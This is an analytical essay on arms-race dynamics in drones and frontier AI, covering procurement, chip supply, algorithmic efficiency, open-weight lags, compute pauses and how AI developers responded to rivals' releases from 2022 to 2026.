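According to Ferguson's opinion essay *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Ukrainian drone makers work directly with front-line units and bring out new versions within weeks. An ordinary FPV drone is useless once an enemy jams its radio link, so in one new version makers replaced the radio with a thin fibre-optic cable, up to 20 kilometres long, that unwinds behind the drone. A Ukrainian-designed drone of this kind scored 99.3 out of 100 in an American competition in early 2026, almost 12 points ahead of the next entry, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026).

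Drones from other makers improved quickly too. In that competition, only 24 per cent of the drones managed to fly 10 kilometres. About six months later, all eleven models that the military tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

When designs change this fast, a stored drone soon loses value. Suppose a country buys b drones a month and its stock loses a share δ of its worth each month. After n months the stock is worth this many new drones:

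W = b · (1 − (1 − δ)^n) / δ

Suppose a country buys 10,000 drones a month and each drone loses 20 per cent of its remaining value every month, a rate invented for illustration. After a year, its 120,000 drones are worth about 47,000 new ones, and at that buying rate the stockpile can never be worth more than 50,000. If the loss is 5 per cent a month, the year's purchases are worth about 92,000 new ones. A country that started buying years ago therefore has a smaller lead than its total purchases suggest, and its current production rate matters more. The Pentagon seems to be planning for this. One official told Task & Purpose (*Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*) that it would cut spending after the first years, to a level that keeps factories active without overproducing.

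### How much of this is AI

People still fly most FPV drones. Fibre-optic drones do well because the cable keeps the human pilot in control, so their success is weak evidence about AI.

Both Russia and Ukraine use AI to find or follow targets. Russia's Lancet attack drone carries a small Nvidia computer that recognises targets in the last part of its flight and helps steer the drone. Ukraine's Avengers software only detects targets, scanning drone video and flagging about 12,000 possible Russian targets a week. Kempkey and colleagues report that neither side has fielded fully autonomous swarms, in which drones coordinate an attack by themselves. In April 2026, Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* also described autonomous coordination at scale as an unsolved technical problem, especially where an enemy can disrupt communications.

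Ferguson is much more confident about AI. He writes that neither armour nor soldiers can compete with swarms of AI-enabled drones, as if such swarms had already decided the fighting. So far, cheap drones flown by human pilots have done most of the damage to older weapons. AI could reduce the need for pilots and radio links, which would make jammers less valuable too.

### American drones, ordered and delivered

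In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. The programme used lessons from Ukraine, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, wanted it to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Officials meant it to supplement expensive weapons rather than replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

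By the deadline, the military seems to have received only hundreds of drones from the Replicator programme. Its former director said his team had delivered hundreds and was on track to meet the goal when he left a few months earlier (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). One analyst warned Congress in 2023 that the Pentagon's normal purchasing rules could not work on Replicator's schedule.

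The United States was also slow to copy the Shahed. Russia began using the Iranian drone in Ukraine in September 2022, and the United States first used its copy, LUCAS, against Iran in March 2026, according to Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*. The response lag between first uses in combat was three and a half years, longer than the time between Dreadnought and Nassau entering service. A Shahed is simple to build, so manufacturing doesn't explain the delay well. The replacement effect probably explains it better, since the United States already had aircraft and cruise missiles that could hit the same targets.

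The Pentagon then set up Drone Dominance, which buys small attack drones through competitions about six months apart. The Ukrainian and Chinese figures below come from Ferguson, and the American ones come from Harper.

| Country | Number of drones | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 10,000–20,000 a day | Production and use in mid-2026 |
| Ukraine | 10 million in 2026 | President Zelensky's forecast |
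| China | 8–15 million in 2026 | Expected output, apparently including civilian drones |
| United States | About 30,000, then 60,000 | Orders after the first competition, and planned purchases after the second |
| United States | More than 200,000 by 2027 | Drone Dominance's target |

These totals mix drones of different sizes, and Ukraine's daily rate amounts to 3.7 to 7.3 million a year, less than Zelensky's forecast. Even so, at that rate Ukraine could meet the American target in ten to twenty days. Deliveries to the Pentagon started slowly, and by June 2026 only one company had finished its order. Tech Times counted 20,000 drones on order that month, although officials said 30,000.

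For 2027 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for drones and related work. This total combines uncrewed programmes from across the military, so the real increase is smaller than news reports suggested by comparing it with the $226 million that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group received for 2026. The request also includes $14.4 billion for defence against drones, almost as much as the $16.9 billion for buying them (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

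Congress had not agreed to this acceleration by the end of November. The administration wanted the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority, but Defense Daily reported that the bill was close to a dead end. The Senate's regular defence bill included $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had said in an interview that without reconciliation the Pentagon might have to sacrifice some "exquisite weapons" (complex and costly ones) to pay for cheap drones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). If it does, the cancellations will show how much the Pentagon values older weapons better than any statement has so far.

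China and European countries have also bought drones without giving up large weapons. China put its third aircraft carrier into service in November 2025, two months after it paraded a new tank alongside uncrewed aircraft and submarines. Britain's 2025 defence review recommended that crewed vehicles make up only a fifth of the army's future mix of weapons, but the army kept upgrading its tanks.

### Whether regional wars speed up great-power races

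Kempkey and colleagues argue that regional wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI between great powers. Strong evidence supports the first part of their argument, that fighting makes new weapons develop and spread faster. The war in Ukraine cut development cycles from years to months. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory.

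They are less sure that this pushes great powers into an arms race, or that such a race would make war between them more likely. Cheap drones may favour defenders, which would make attacking less tempting. They also cite Paul Scharre's objection that military spending on AI is not growing at the abnormally high rates of a real arms race. Rivals may be modernising in parallel, and much of the investment may have little to do with any particular war.

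The American programmes support the first part better than the second. Officials said Replicator drew on Ukraine's experience, but Hicks justified it by the size of China's existing forces, not by any Chinese response to the war. The Pentagon published its Drone Dominance plan three months before the war with Iran began, so that war cannot have prompted it. Chinese orders that rose because of American ones, or the reverse, would be stronger evidence of a race.

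### Can defences catch up?

Fox News reported that in the 2026 war, Iranian drones and missiles forced American and allied forces to fire expensive interceptors at much cheaper drones. The price of what a drone would have hit matters more than the difference in price between drone and interceptor, which commentators often cite. A $2 million missile is well worth firing if it saves a $2 billion destroyer. The danger is running out of missiles, because a rival can usually build cheap drones faster than the defender can replace interceptors.

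Ferguson argues that the United States lost a war it should have won, because it relied on increasingly obsolete weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives a different opinion. The committee thought American operations in 2026 showed the "continued tactical excellence" of exquisite systems, although it also criticised thin munitions stocks and slowness in applying lessons from recent wars. It was asking for money for both kinds of weapon, so it was not neutral either.

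Older weapons have remained useful after similar threats. In the 1880s many naval officers expected cheap torpedo boats to make battleships obsolete. Navies responded with quick-firing guns and a new type of escort, the destroyer, and kept building battleships for another sixty years. In 1973 Egyptian anti-tank missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks within days, but armies learned to send infantry and artillery with their tanks and later improved the armour. These responses only partly restored the older weapons' value, because battleships that needed destroyer escorts cost more to use.

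Defences against drones may follow the same course. Ferguson himself thinks that Ukraine, using jamming and many drones of its own, defends itself well against everything except ballistic missiles. If interceptor drones become as cheap as the drones they destroy, tanks and ships could regain some of their value, though they would need constant protection. Governments are still investing in large crewed weapons. The United States is continuing with a new crewed fighter and bomber, and in November 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect funding for a new battleship, according to Defense Daily's *DIU Adds $500 Million Extended Range Strike Challenge*.

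## How far hardware sets the pace in AI

A drone maker can change a design in weeks, whereas a navy needed years to build a new class of battleship. AI is slow in some ways and fast in others. A *frontier model*, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of expensive chips to train, but the finished model is a file that its owner can copy in hours. How quickly a rival can respond therefore depends on whether it lacks the chips or only the model.

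### What an AI developer has to lose

| Part of the stockpile | What would devalue it | How long a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A faster generation of chips | Months for a buyer with access, years for a country that must make its own |
| Data centres and power supply | Little, though new chips may need more power and cooling | Four months to several years |
| Trained models | A better method, better data or a larger training run | About three months of training, plus earlier experiments |
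| Training data | Better ways to filter data or generate it artificially | Weeks or months, longer if experts must write it |
| Methods | A better method | Months, once others know that it works |
| Staff | A change of approach that makes their experience less useful | As long as it takes to hire |

The times for data and staff are rough judgements. Chips and trained models are the closest equivalents of ships, because a developer has already paid for them and can use them immediately. Methods are more like the plans in a navy's design office, and a company can still use a method after rivals learn it.

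### Better methods and better chips

HMS Dreadnought made existing battleships less valuable. A better training method, by contrast, makes existing chips more productive, much as a better shell improved the ships that could fire it. But it reduces the value of models trained with the old method.

*Compute* is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. *Algorithmic efficiency* rises when better methods reach a given capability with less compute. Suppose a leader has 100,000 chips and a rival has 50,000 of the same kind. The table compares a method that triples efficiency with a new chip that does three times as much work for the same price, measuring each side's strength in thousands of old chips using the old method.

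| Situation | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Only the leader has the new method | 300 | 50 | 6.0 |
| Both have the new method | 300 | 150 | 2.0 |
| Both buy 50,000 new chips | 250 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Only the leader can buy 50,000 new chips | 250 | 50 | 5.0 |

The method lets 100,000 chips do the work of 300,000. Once the rival learns it, the two sides' computing power returns to its old ratio. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, makes the same point about real companies. If both sides benefit equally from an improvement, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

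Trained models lose value as soon as anyone has the new method. If a model took 100,000 chips three months to train, the same chips could reproduce it in one month with the new method. The old model is then worth a third as much, measured by replacement cost, no matter who owns it.

The new chip's effect is more like Dreadnought's, because each old chip is now worth a third of a new one. If each company had bought 50,000 more old chips, the leader would be ahead by 1.5 to 1. If each buys 50,000 new chips instead, the lead shrinks to 1.25 to 1, because the leader's old stock makes up less of its total. This helps the rival only if it can buy the new chips.

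Real chips lose value more slowly than in this example. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years. For leading chips, the median time from release to the last frontier model trained on them was 3.9 years. By then, at that rate of improvement, new chips would do about three times as much work per dollar. Old chips are still useful for running models, unless power is scarce and the owner needs it for more efficient chips.

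New chip generations have not caused an obvious redesign gap. The computing capacity that chip companies add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, although this total could hide delays by individual buyers. If that growth had continued for long enough, about 60 per cent of all the AI computing capacity ever sold would be less than a year old. At its current rate, the industry could replace the whole stock in about 1.2 years, whereas Britain in 1904 would have needed about 19 years to replace its battleships. An AI leader therefore has much less to fear than Britain did from an advance that devalues its existing stock.

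### How fast methods improve

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.1 times to 300 times. It gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At ten times a year, a given capability needs a tenth as much compute to train after one year.

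Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences in method. One method finds the models that reached a given capability level with the least compute, then plots how quickly that requirement fell. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI-safety institute MIRI, does this with a combined benchmark score and finds that the compute needed halves every two months. But the trend line for each capability level rests on few models, and the author chose the weights for averaging the lines. Another method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of about three each year, but they assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time.

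Estimates also depend on what counts as a method. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and estimates progress at only about 1.6 times a year. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the measured improvement to better training data, on which the large developers spend heavily. Better data, like a better algorithm, lets the same hardware produce a better model.

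The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute has also been growing, by about five times a year for the models that use the most. Multiplying this by the efficiency gain gives the growth in *effective compute*, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same results with the old methods. The last column shows the share of doublings in effective compute that came from using more compute.

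| Estimate of efficiency | Gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 8 times | 77% |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 15 times | 59% |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 50 times | 41% |
| MIRI | 60 times | 300 times | 28% |

More compute therefore accounts for between a quarter and three quarters of the growth. This range may understate the importance of compute, because some methods work better in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements gave a gain of 7.9 times, well short of the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

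The researchers then compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the much larger training runs of 2023, they attributed most of the historical gain to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. Epoch AI objects that this extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude.

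If this pattern holds, a method that spreads to everyone can still leave the leader further ahead. For example, it might triple the output of the leader's 100,000 chips but multiply the output of the rival's 50,000 by only 2.5. Once both were using the method, the leader's advantage in output would be 2.4 to 1, rather than the original 2 to 1.

Evidence also suggests that final training runs do not always need to grow. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably still higher. More chips let a company run more experiments, even if the final training run needs fewer of them.

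### How methods reach rivals

Some methods spread because their inventors publish them. Google researchers described the Transformer in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google in language models. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) uses this example to argue that a leader's progress often speeds up its competitors.

*Open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spread a capability and clues about how to build it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used Meta's open Llama models for some smaller versions of its R1 model. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers.

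Developers can also train a model on a rival's outputs, a practice they loosely call *distillation*. The American developer Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold but cannot eliminate it. Smaller models learn less from distillation. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent, while models distilled from it scored 62.1 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 per cent with 1.5 billion.

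Knowing that an approach works can save a rival a lot of time. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek already had the hardware it needed, unlike the Soviet atomic project, which had to find uranium and build reactors.

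Arbel and Tokson think o1 moved the competition from chips to algorithms, where Chinese companies could do better. Epoch AI is more sceptical that followers gain so much, because researchers move from small companies to large ones and leaders can copy followers in return. Copying is easier if the followers' models are open. Followers also still need compute for experiments and for a new training run, which might take three months. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that secret methods and private data could slow the spread of advances to smaller developers.

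The two explanations for R1 are hard to separate because DeepSeek may have relied on several channels at once. But the case shows that a company can match a new kind of model within months without first building a new generation of hardware.

### How far behind the followers are

The *open-weight lag* is the time from the release of a leading closed model to the release of an open-weight model with the same capability. Epoch AI calculates this lag from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

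Individual models can lag by more than the average. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The margins of error are several points wide, so comparing one pair of models is weak evidence.

Open models' lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. The four-month average is therefore probably too low for general ability.

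Followers lagged longer when they needed to match a model's scale. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took over a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The first capable open reasoning model, R1, came only four months after o1, though it did not fully catch up.

The efficiency estimates allow a rough check on these lags. If a follower has k times less compute than the leader, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it can match the leader's model after

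L = ln(k) / ln(g) years.

With a tenfold gap in training compute, a follower would need just over two years to match the leader's model if efficiency triples each year, one year if it improves tenfold, and about seven months if it improves sixtyfold. One example in Epoch AI's data favours the fast end of this range. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 less than six months earlier, and apparently used about eleven times less training compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and followers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks. But followers should improve faster than the field as a whole, because they can use discoveries and outputs from the models they are chasing.

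Leading companies overtake each other even faster. In the same data, the highest score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google again in February 2026 and back to OpenAI in March. Some of the margins were under one point, much smaller than the measurement error, so the number of lead changes is less certain than the fact that the companies were close. These companies all had very large amounts of compute, so their short lags are good evidence of how quickly companies with plenty of hardware can match each other's methods, but weaker evidence about smaller companies.

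### Memory, power and export controls

Matching a rival's hardware usually takes longer than matching its methods, because a developer cannot always buy more chips when it wants them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, which is stacked to feed data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI thinks this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. In that year, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. The scarcest part limits how fast factories can make chips, as armour plate limited how fast Germany could build dreadnoughts.

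Chips also need buildings and electricity. A leading chip draws about 1,000 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts before cooling. Construction times vary widely. Elon Musk's xAI said it opened its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an existing factory building and brought in its own gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses 170 megawatts and should reach 351 megawatts over a year later, in early 2028. A more efficient method could produce the same increase in useful work without any construction.

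American policy makes hardware even scarcer in China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, must use less advanced factories. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. Total output is expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design, that would have the same processing power.

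| Company | Chips produced in 2026 | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million |
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The comparison leaves out software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls another weakness of Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's individual chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Memory is the main bottleneck for now, and if Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

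Chinese companies have found several ways around the shortage. Supply figures suggest they stockpiled memory in late 2024, before American controls on it took effect. Huawei links hundreds of weaker chips into one large system. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

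Looser American export controls could relieve China's shortage of AI chips much faster than new factories could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Physical limits prevent Huawei from catching up, but Chinese AI developers are also short of chips because of American export decisions.

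Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. These models are months behind the leaders, even though Huawei's chips are years behind Nvidia's. Imported and smuggled chips explain part of the difference, and copied methods probably explain much of the rest. Export controls have not kept Chinese developers years behind, but the lag might have been shorter without them, and a widening gap in compute could still lengthen it.

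### Whether a halt in training stores up progress

Chip shortages would matter less to a developer that kept buying hardware while it was not training new models. The *hardware-overhang* argument against pausing AI development is that if chips accumulate during a pause, developers can train much larger models as soon as it ends. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in February 2023, when he wrote that developing advanced AI sooner would leave less of a "compute overhang".

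Suppose training compute normally grows fivefold a year, and every developer stops large training runs for two years but keeps buying chips at the planned rate. The first run after the halt could use 25 times as much compute as the last one before it. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would rise 225-fold.

The developers would only have returned to the path they were already on, which in the terms used for navies is a resumption rather than an acceleration. But society would face two years of progress at once, with no intermediate models to learn from. A pause might still be worthwhile if people used the two years to make the next models safer.

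If developers could not use new chips for training, chip orders would probably fall but not stop. Manufacturers would then have less reason to build factories, and the overhang would be smaller. British armour firms closed after the Washington Treaty because their orders fell. AI differs because customers would still pay to use existing models, and many of the chips that run them can also train new ones.

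Jumping straight to a much larger training run is also difficult. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. They based it partly on small models, and later research found that it recommended too little data for large ones. Developers returning from a long halt might make similar mistakes and need some medium-sized runs first, which would make the increase more gradual.

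Research during the halt could make the overhang larger or smaller. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with fixed compute might develop methods that work best for small training runs and would help less when developers resumed large ones. But it also points out that some algorithms help only when developers have enough training compute. Like the chips, those algorithms would go unused until the halt ended.

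Governments could agree to limit chips as well as training, which would address the overhang more directly, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that efficiency gains would gradually undermine any fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, the limit has to fall ninefold over two years to keep that capability out of reach. At sixtyfold a year, it would have to fall 3,600-fold. Eventually, small, unmonitored groups of chips could be enough to achieve the capability.

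The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a long halt that stops training but lets research and chip orders continue. It is weak against a halt of a few weeks, when few extra chips would arrive, and against a halt that also cuts chip production.

### Which response lags depend on hardware

Germany needed new guns and hulls to match Dreadnought, but an AI developer that learns of a better method can usually use it on chips it already owns. This removes the main cause of a redesign gap. The developer still has to work out the method, test it and train a model, which seems to take about three to seven months. Testing and training take longer with fewer chips, so hardware affects the length of the lag but does not fully determine it.

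Hardware matters more if the leader's advance comes from scale. A rival with a tenth of the compute must then either buy chips and find power for them, which may take months or years, or wait for better methods to reduce the compute it needs. The lag is longest for a country that has to produce its own advanced chips. Better methods won't shorten Huawei's three-to-four-year lag in hardware, though they can make it less important for Chinese AI models.

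AI systems that do AI research could weaken the influence of hardware further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether such systems could keep speeding up progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The systems would need to become both more capable, taking over more kinds of research task, and more efficient, getting more research out of each chip. Without the gains in efficiency, the same chips would be spread thinly over more tasks, and if only efficiency improved, the tasks that only humans could do would limit progress.

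Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both figures are above one. His estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error, and progress accelerates in 49 per cent of his simulations. The speed of efficiency gains matters most. Acceleration was sustained in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

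The model counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers. It leaves out the chips they would need for experiments and for training new models, so it cannot show whether a shortage of those chips would stop the acceleration.

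## How AI developers and governments responded to rivals' jumps, 2022–2026

Training an AI model alone takes about three months, so a model that a rival releases within weeks of an advance was probably already in development, like the battleships completed soon after Dreadnought. Changes to budgets, organisation and schedules are better evidence of a reaction.

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Early in December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He told them that the company would release a model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI must have trained most or all of that model before Gemini 3 came out, so the real reaction was Altman's decision to postpone advertising and other new products to let staff work on ChatGPT.

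### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it was no better than Google's on the usual measure, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects called MMLU. OpenAI's model scored 70 per cent, while Google's PaLM had scored 69 per cent in April and a tuned version had reached 75 per cent in October. Google had the capability but had not released it in a public chatbot.

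ChatGPT threatened Google's search engine, because people might ask a chatbot instead, but it did little to devalue Google's models. This is an example of the replacement effect, since Google had more to lose than OpenAI from a product that gave one answer and left less room for advertisements. Google also worried that a chatbot's mistakes could damage its reputation.

Google reorganised quickly. Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had "upended" the work of several groups for the period up to a conference the following May, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. He also met several times with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin (ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*). The Decoder describes an order to add generative AI within months to every Google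 service with more than a billion users, and plans for more than 20 AI products in 2023. Almost all of this comes from leaks to the New York Times and Bloomberg, but Google confirmed the general picture in April 2023 by merging its two main AI laboratories.

Google took 111 days to answer ChatGPT with a public chatbot, but almost eleven months to answer GPT-4 with a comparable model. It opened the chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, which scored 86 per cent on MMLU. Google's first comparable model, Gemini Ultra, reached customers in February 2024. It scored slightly below or slightly above GPT-4 on MMLU, depending on how the questions were asked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that Google was competing seriously a year and a half after recognising the threat.

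During this delay, Google mostly had to decide to compete and then reorganise. A shortage of hardware does not explain the delay well, because Google designed its own AI chips and ran some of the world's largest data centres. It also employed many of the researchers whose methods OpenAI had used.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI's o1, first released as a preview on 12 September 2024, made models that answer without first reasoning at length less valuable, at least for mathematics and programming. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview and 46 days after the full version came out in December. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, compared with 79.2 per cent for the full version of o1 and 9 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

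DeepSeek was already working on something close to o1 when OpenAI released it. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had published the training technique that it later used for R1. It released a preview of its own reasoning model in November, only 69 days after OpenAI's. Arbel and Tokson think competitors redirected their efforts once o1 had shown that the approach worked, which is plausible. DeepSeek's internal schedule for the summer of 2024 would show how much o1 changed its plans.

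American investors reacted more strongly to DeepSeek's R1 than rivals had to o1. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, which took almost $600 billion off the company's value. Investors seem to have thought that if DeepSeek could build such a model cheaply, developers would need fewer chips. But a better method makes existing chips more productive, and developers kept buying more. Nvidia's share price recovered by the summer.

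The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The phrase was not new, since the investor Kai-Fu Lee had already used it for the effect on China of AlphaGo, a Google program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Applied to R1, the comparison has three parts:

- *A rival had taken the lead.* The Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States did. R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released months earlier.
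- *The leader sped up in response.* After Sputnik, the United States brought forward its missile programmes. In January 2025 the big American spending plans were already in place. Microsoft had announced $80 billion for data centres on 3 January, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion, the day after R1's release.
- *Observers misjudged what the rival had.* This part of the comparison works best. Many people took DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million as the cost of building R1, though it covered only the final training run of the model underneath it. Americans in 1957 had similarly inferred a large missile force from a successful rocket.

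American policy had also changed direction before the alarm over R1. President Trump revoked his predecessor's safety-reporting rules on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1, and signed an order against barriers to AI development three days later. His administration published a plan called "Winning the Race" that July. Arbel and Tokson see the idea of a race against China as central to the administration's turn towards deregulation. R1 may have helped the administration win support for the plan, but it can't have caused a change that began on the day of its release.

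Some of OpenAI's behaviour did change. Altman said on 27 January 2025 that the company would bring forward some releases. Its next model, o3-mini, came out four days later, but he had already promised in December to release it around the end of January. OpenAI's move towards open-weight models is better evidence that R1 influenced the company. After R1 came out, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, and in August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

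*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely exaggerated, but the paper usefully compares R1 with two Chinese models of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which it says can do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic charges for. Those models threaten American companies' business more than R1 did, although they caused much less alarm.

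### Meta's year between flagship models

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and did not release another flagship model until Muse Spark in April 2026, 368 days later. If Meta had paused to redesign, as Germany did, its budget should have stayed high and its designers should have been busy during the gap.

Meta released Llama 4 seven months after OpenAI's o1, without a long-reasoning version, and users were disappointed. Meta also previewed a much larger model in the same family, Behemoth, but never released it. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. Fortune reported that top OpenAI researchers left for Wang's group and for Thinking Machines, a new company. Meta planned $60–65 billion of capital spending for 2025 and spent about $72 billion. When it released Muse Spark, it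 said it had spent nine months rebuilding its methods.

Meta therefore had a redesign gap rather than a voluntary pause. However, training runs are secret, so only the gap in releases is visible, and Meta probably started and abandoned several models in that year. Rivals' advances were also only part of the cause. Meta had damaged trust in its own work by entering a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on a popular leaderboard. In that respect the case is closer to that of the ironclad Fury, which the Admiralty halted in 1871 because it no longer trusted the design.

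The gap in German battleship building came partly from the need for new guns and turrets, whereas Meta already had one of the world's largest collections of AI chips and used the year to replace methods and people. Meta claimed that Muse Spark could match Llama 4 with less than a tenth of the computing power. By that figure, the old model had lost more than 90 per cent of its value, measured by replacement cost, while the chips that trained it had become more valuable.

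Meta resumed releasing models at a faster pace. By mid-November 2026 it had released seven that year, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). But it did not regain the lead. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems solve unfamiliar problems, lists a score of 57.5 per cent for an open version of Muse Spark on its puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 in October, compared with 91.3 per cent for a Google model tested that week (ARC Prize's *Results*). In November Meta responded asymmetrically by releasing Muse Ember, a much cheaper model for a different job. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and does repetitive work while a larger model plans (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

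### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

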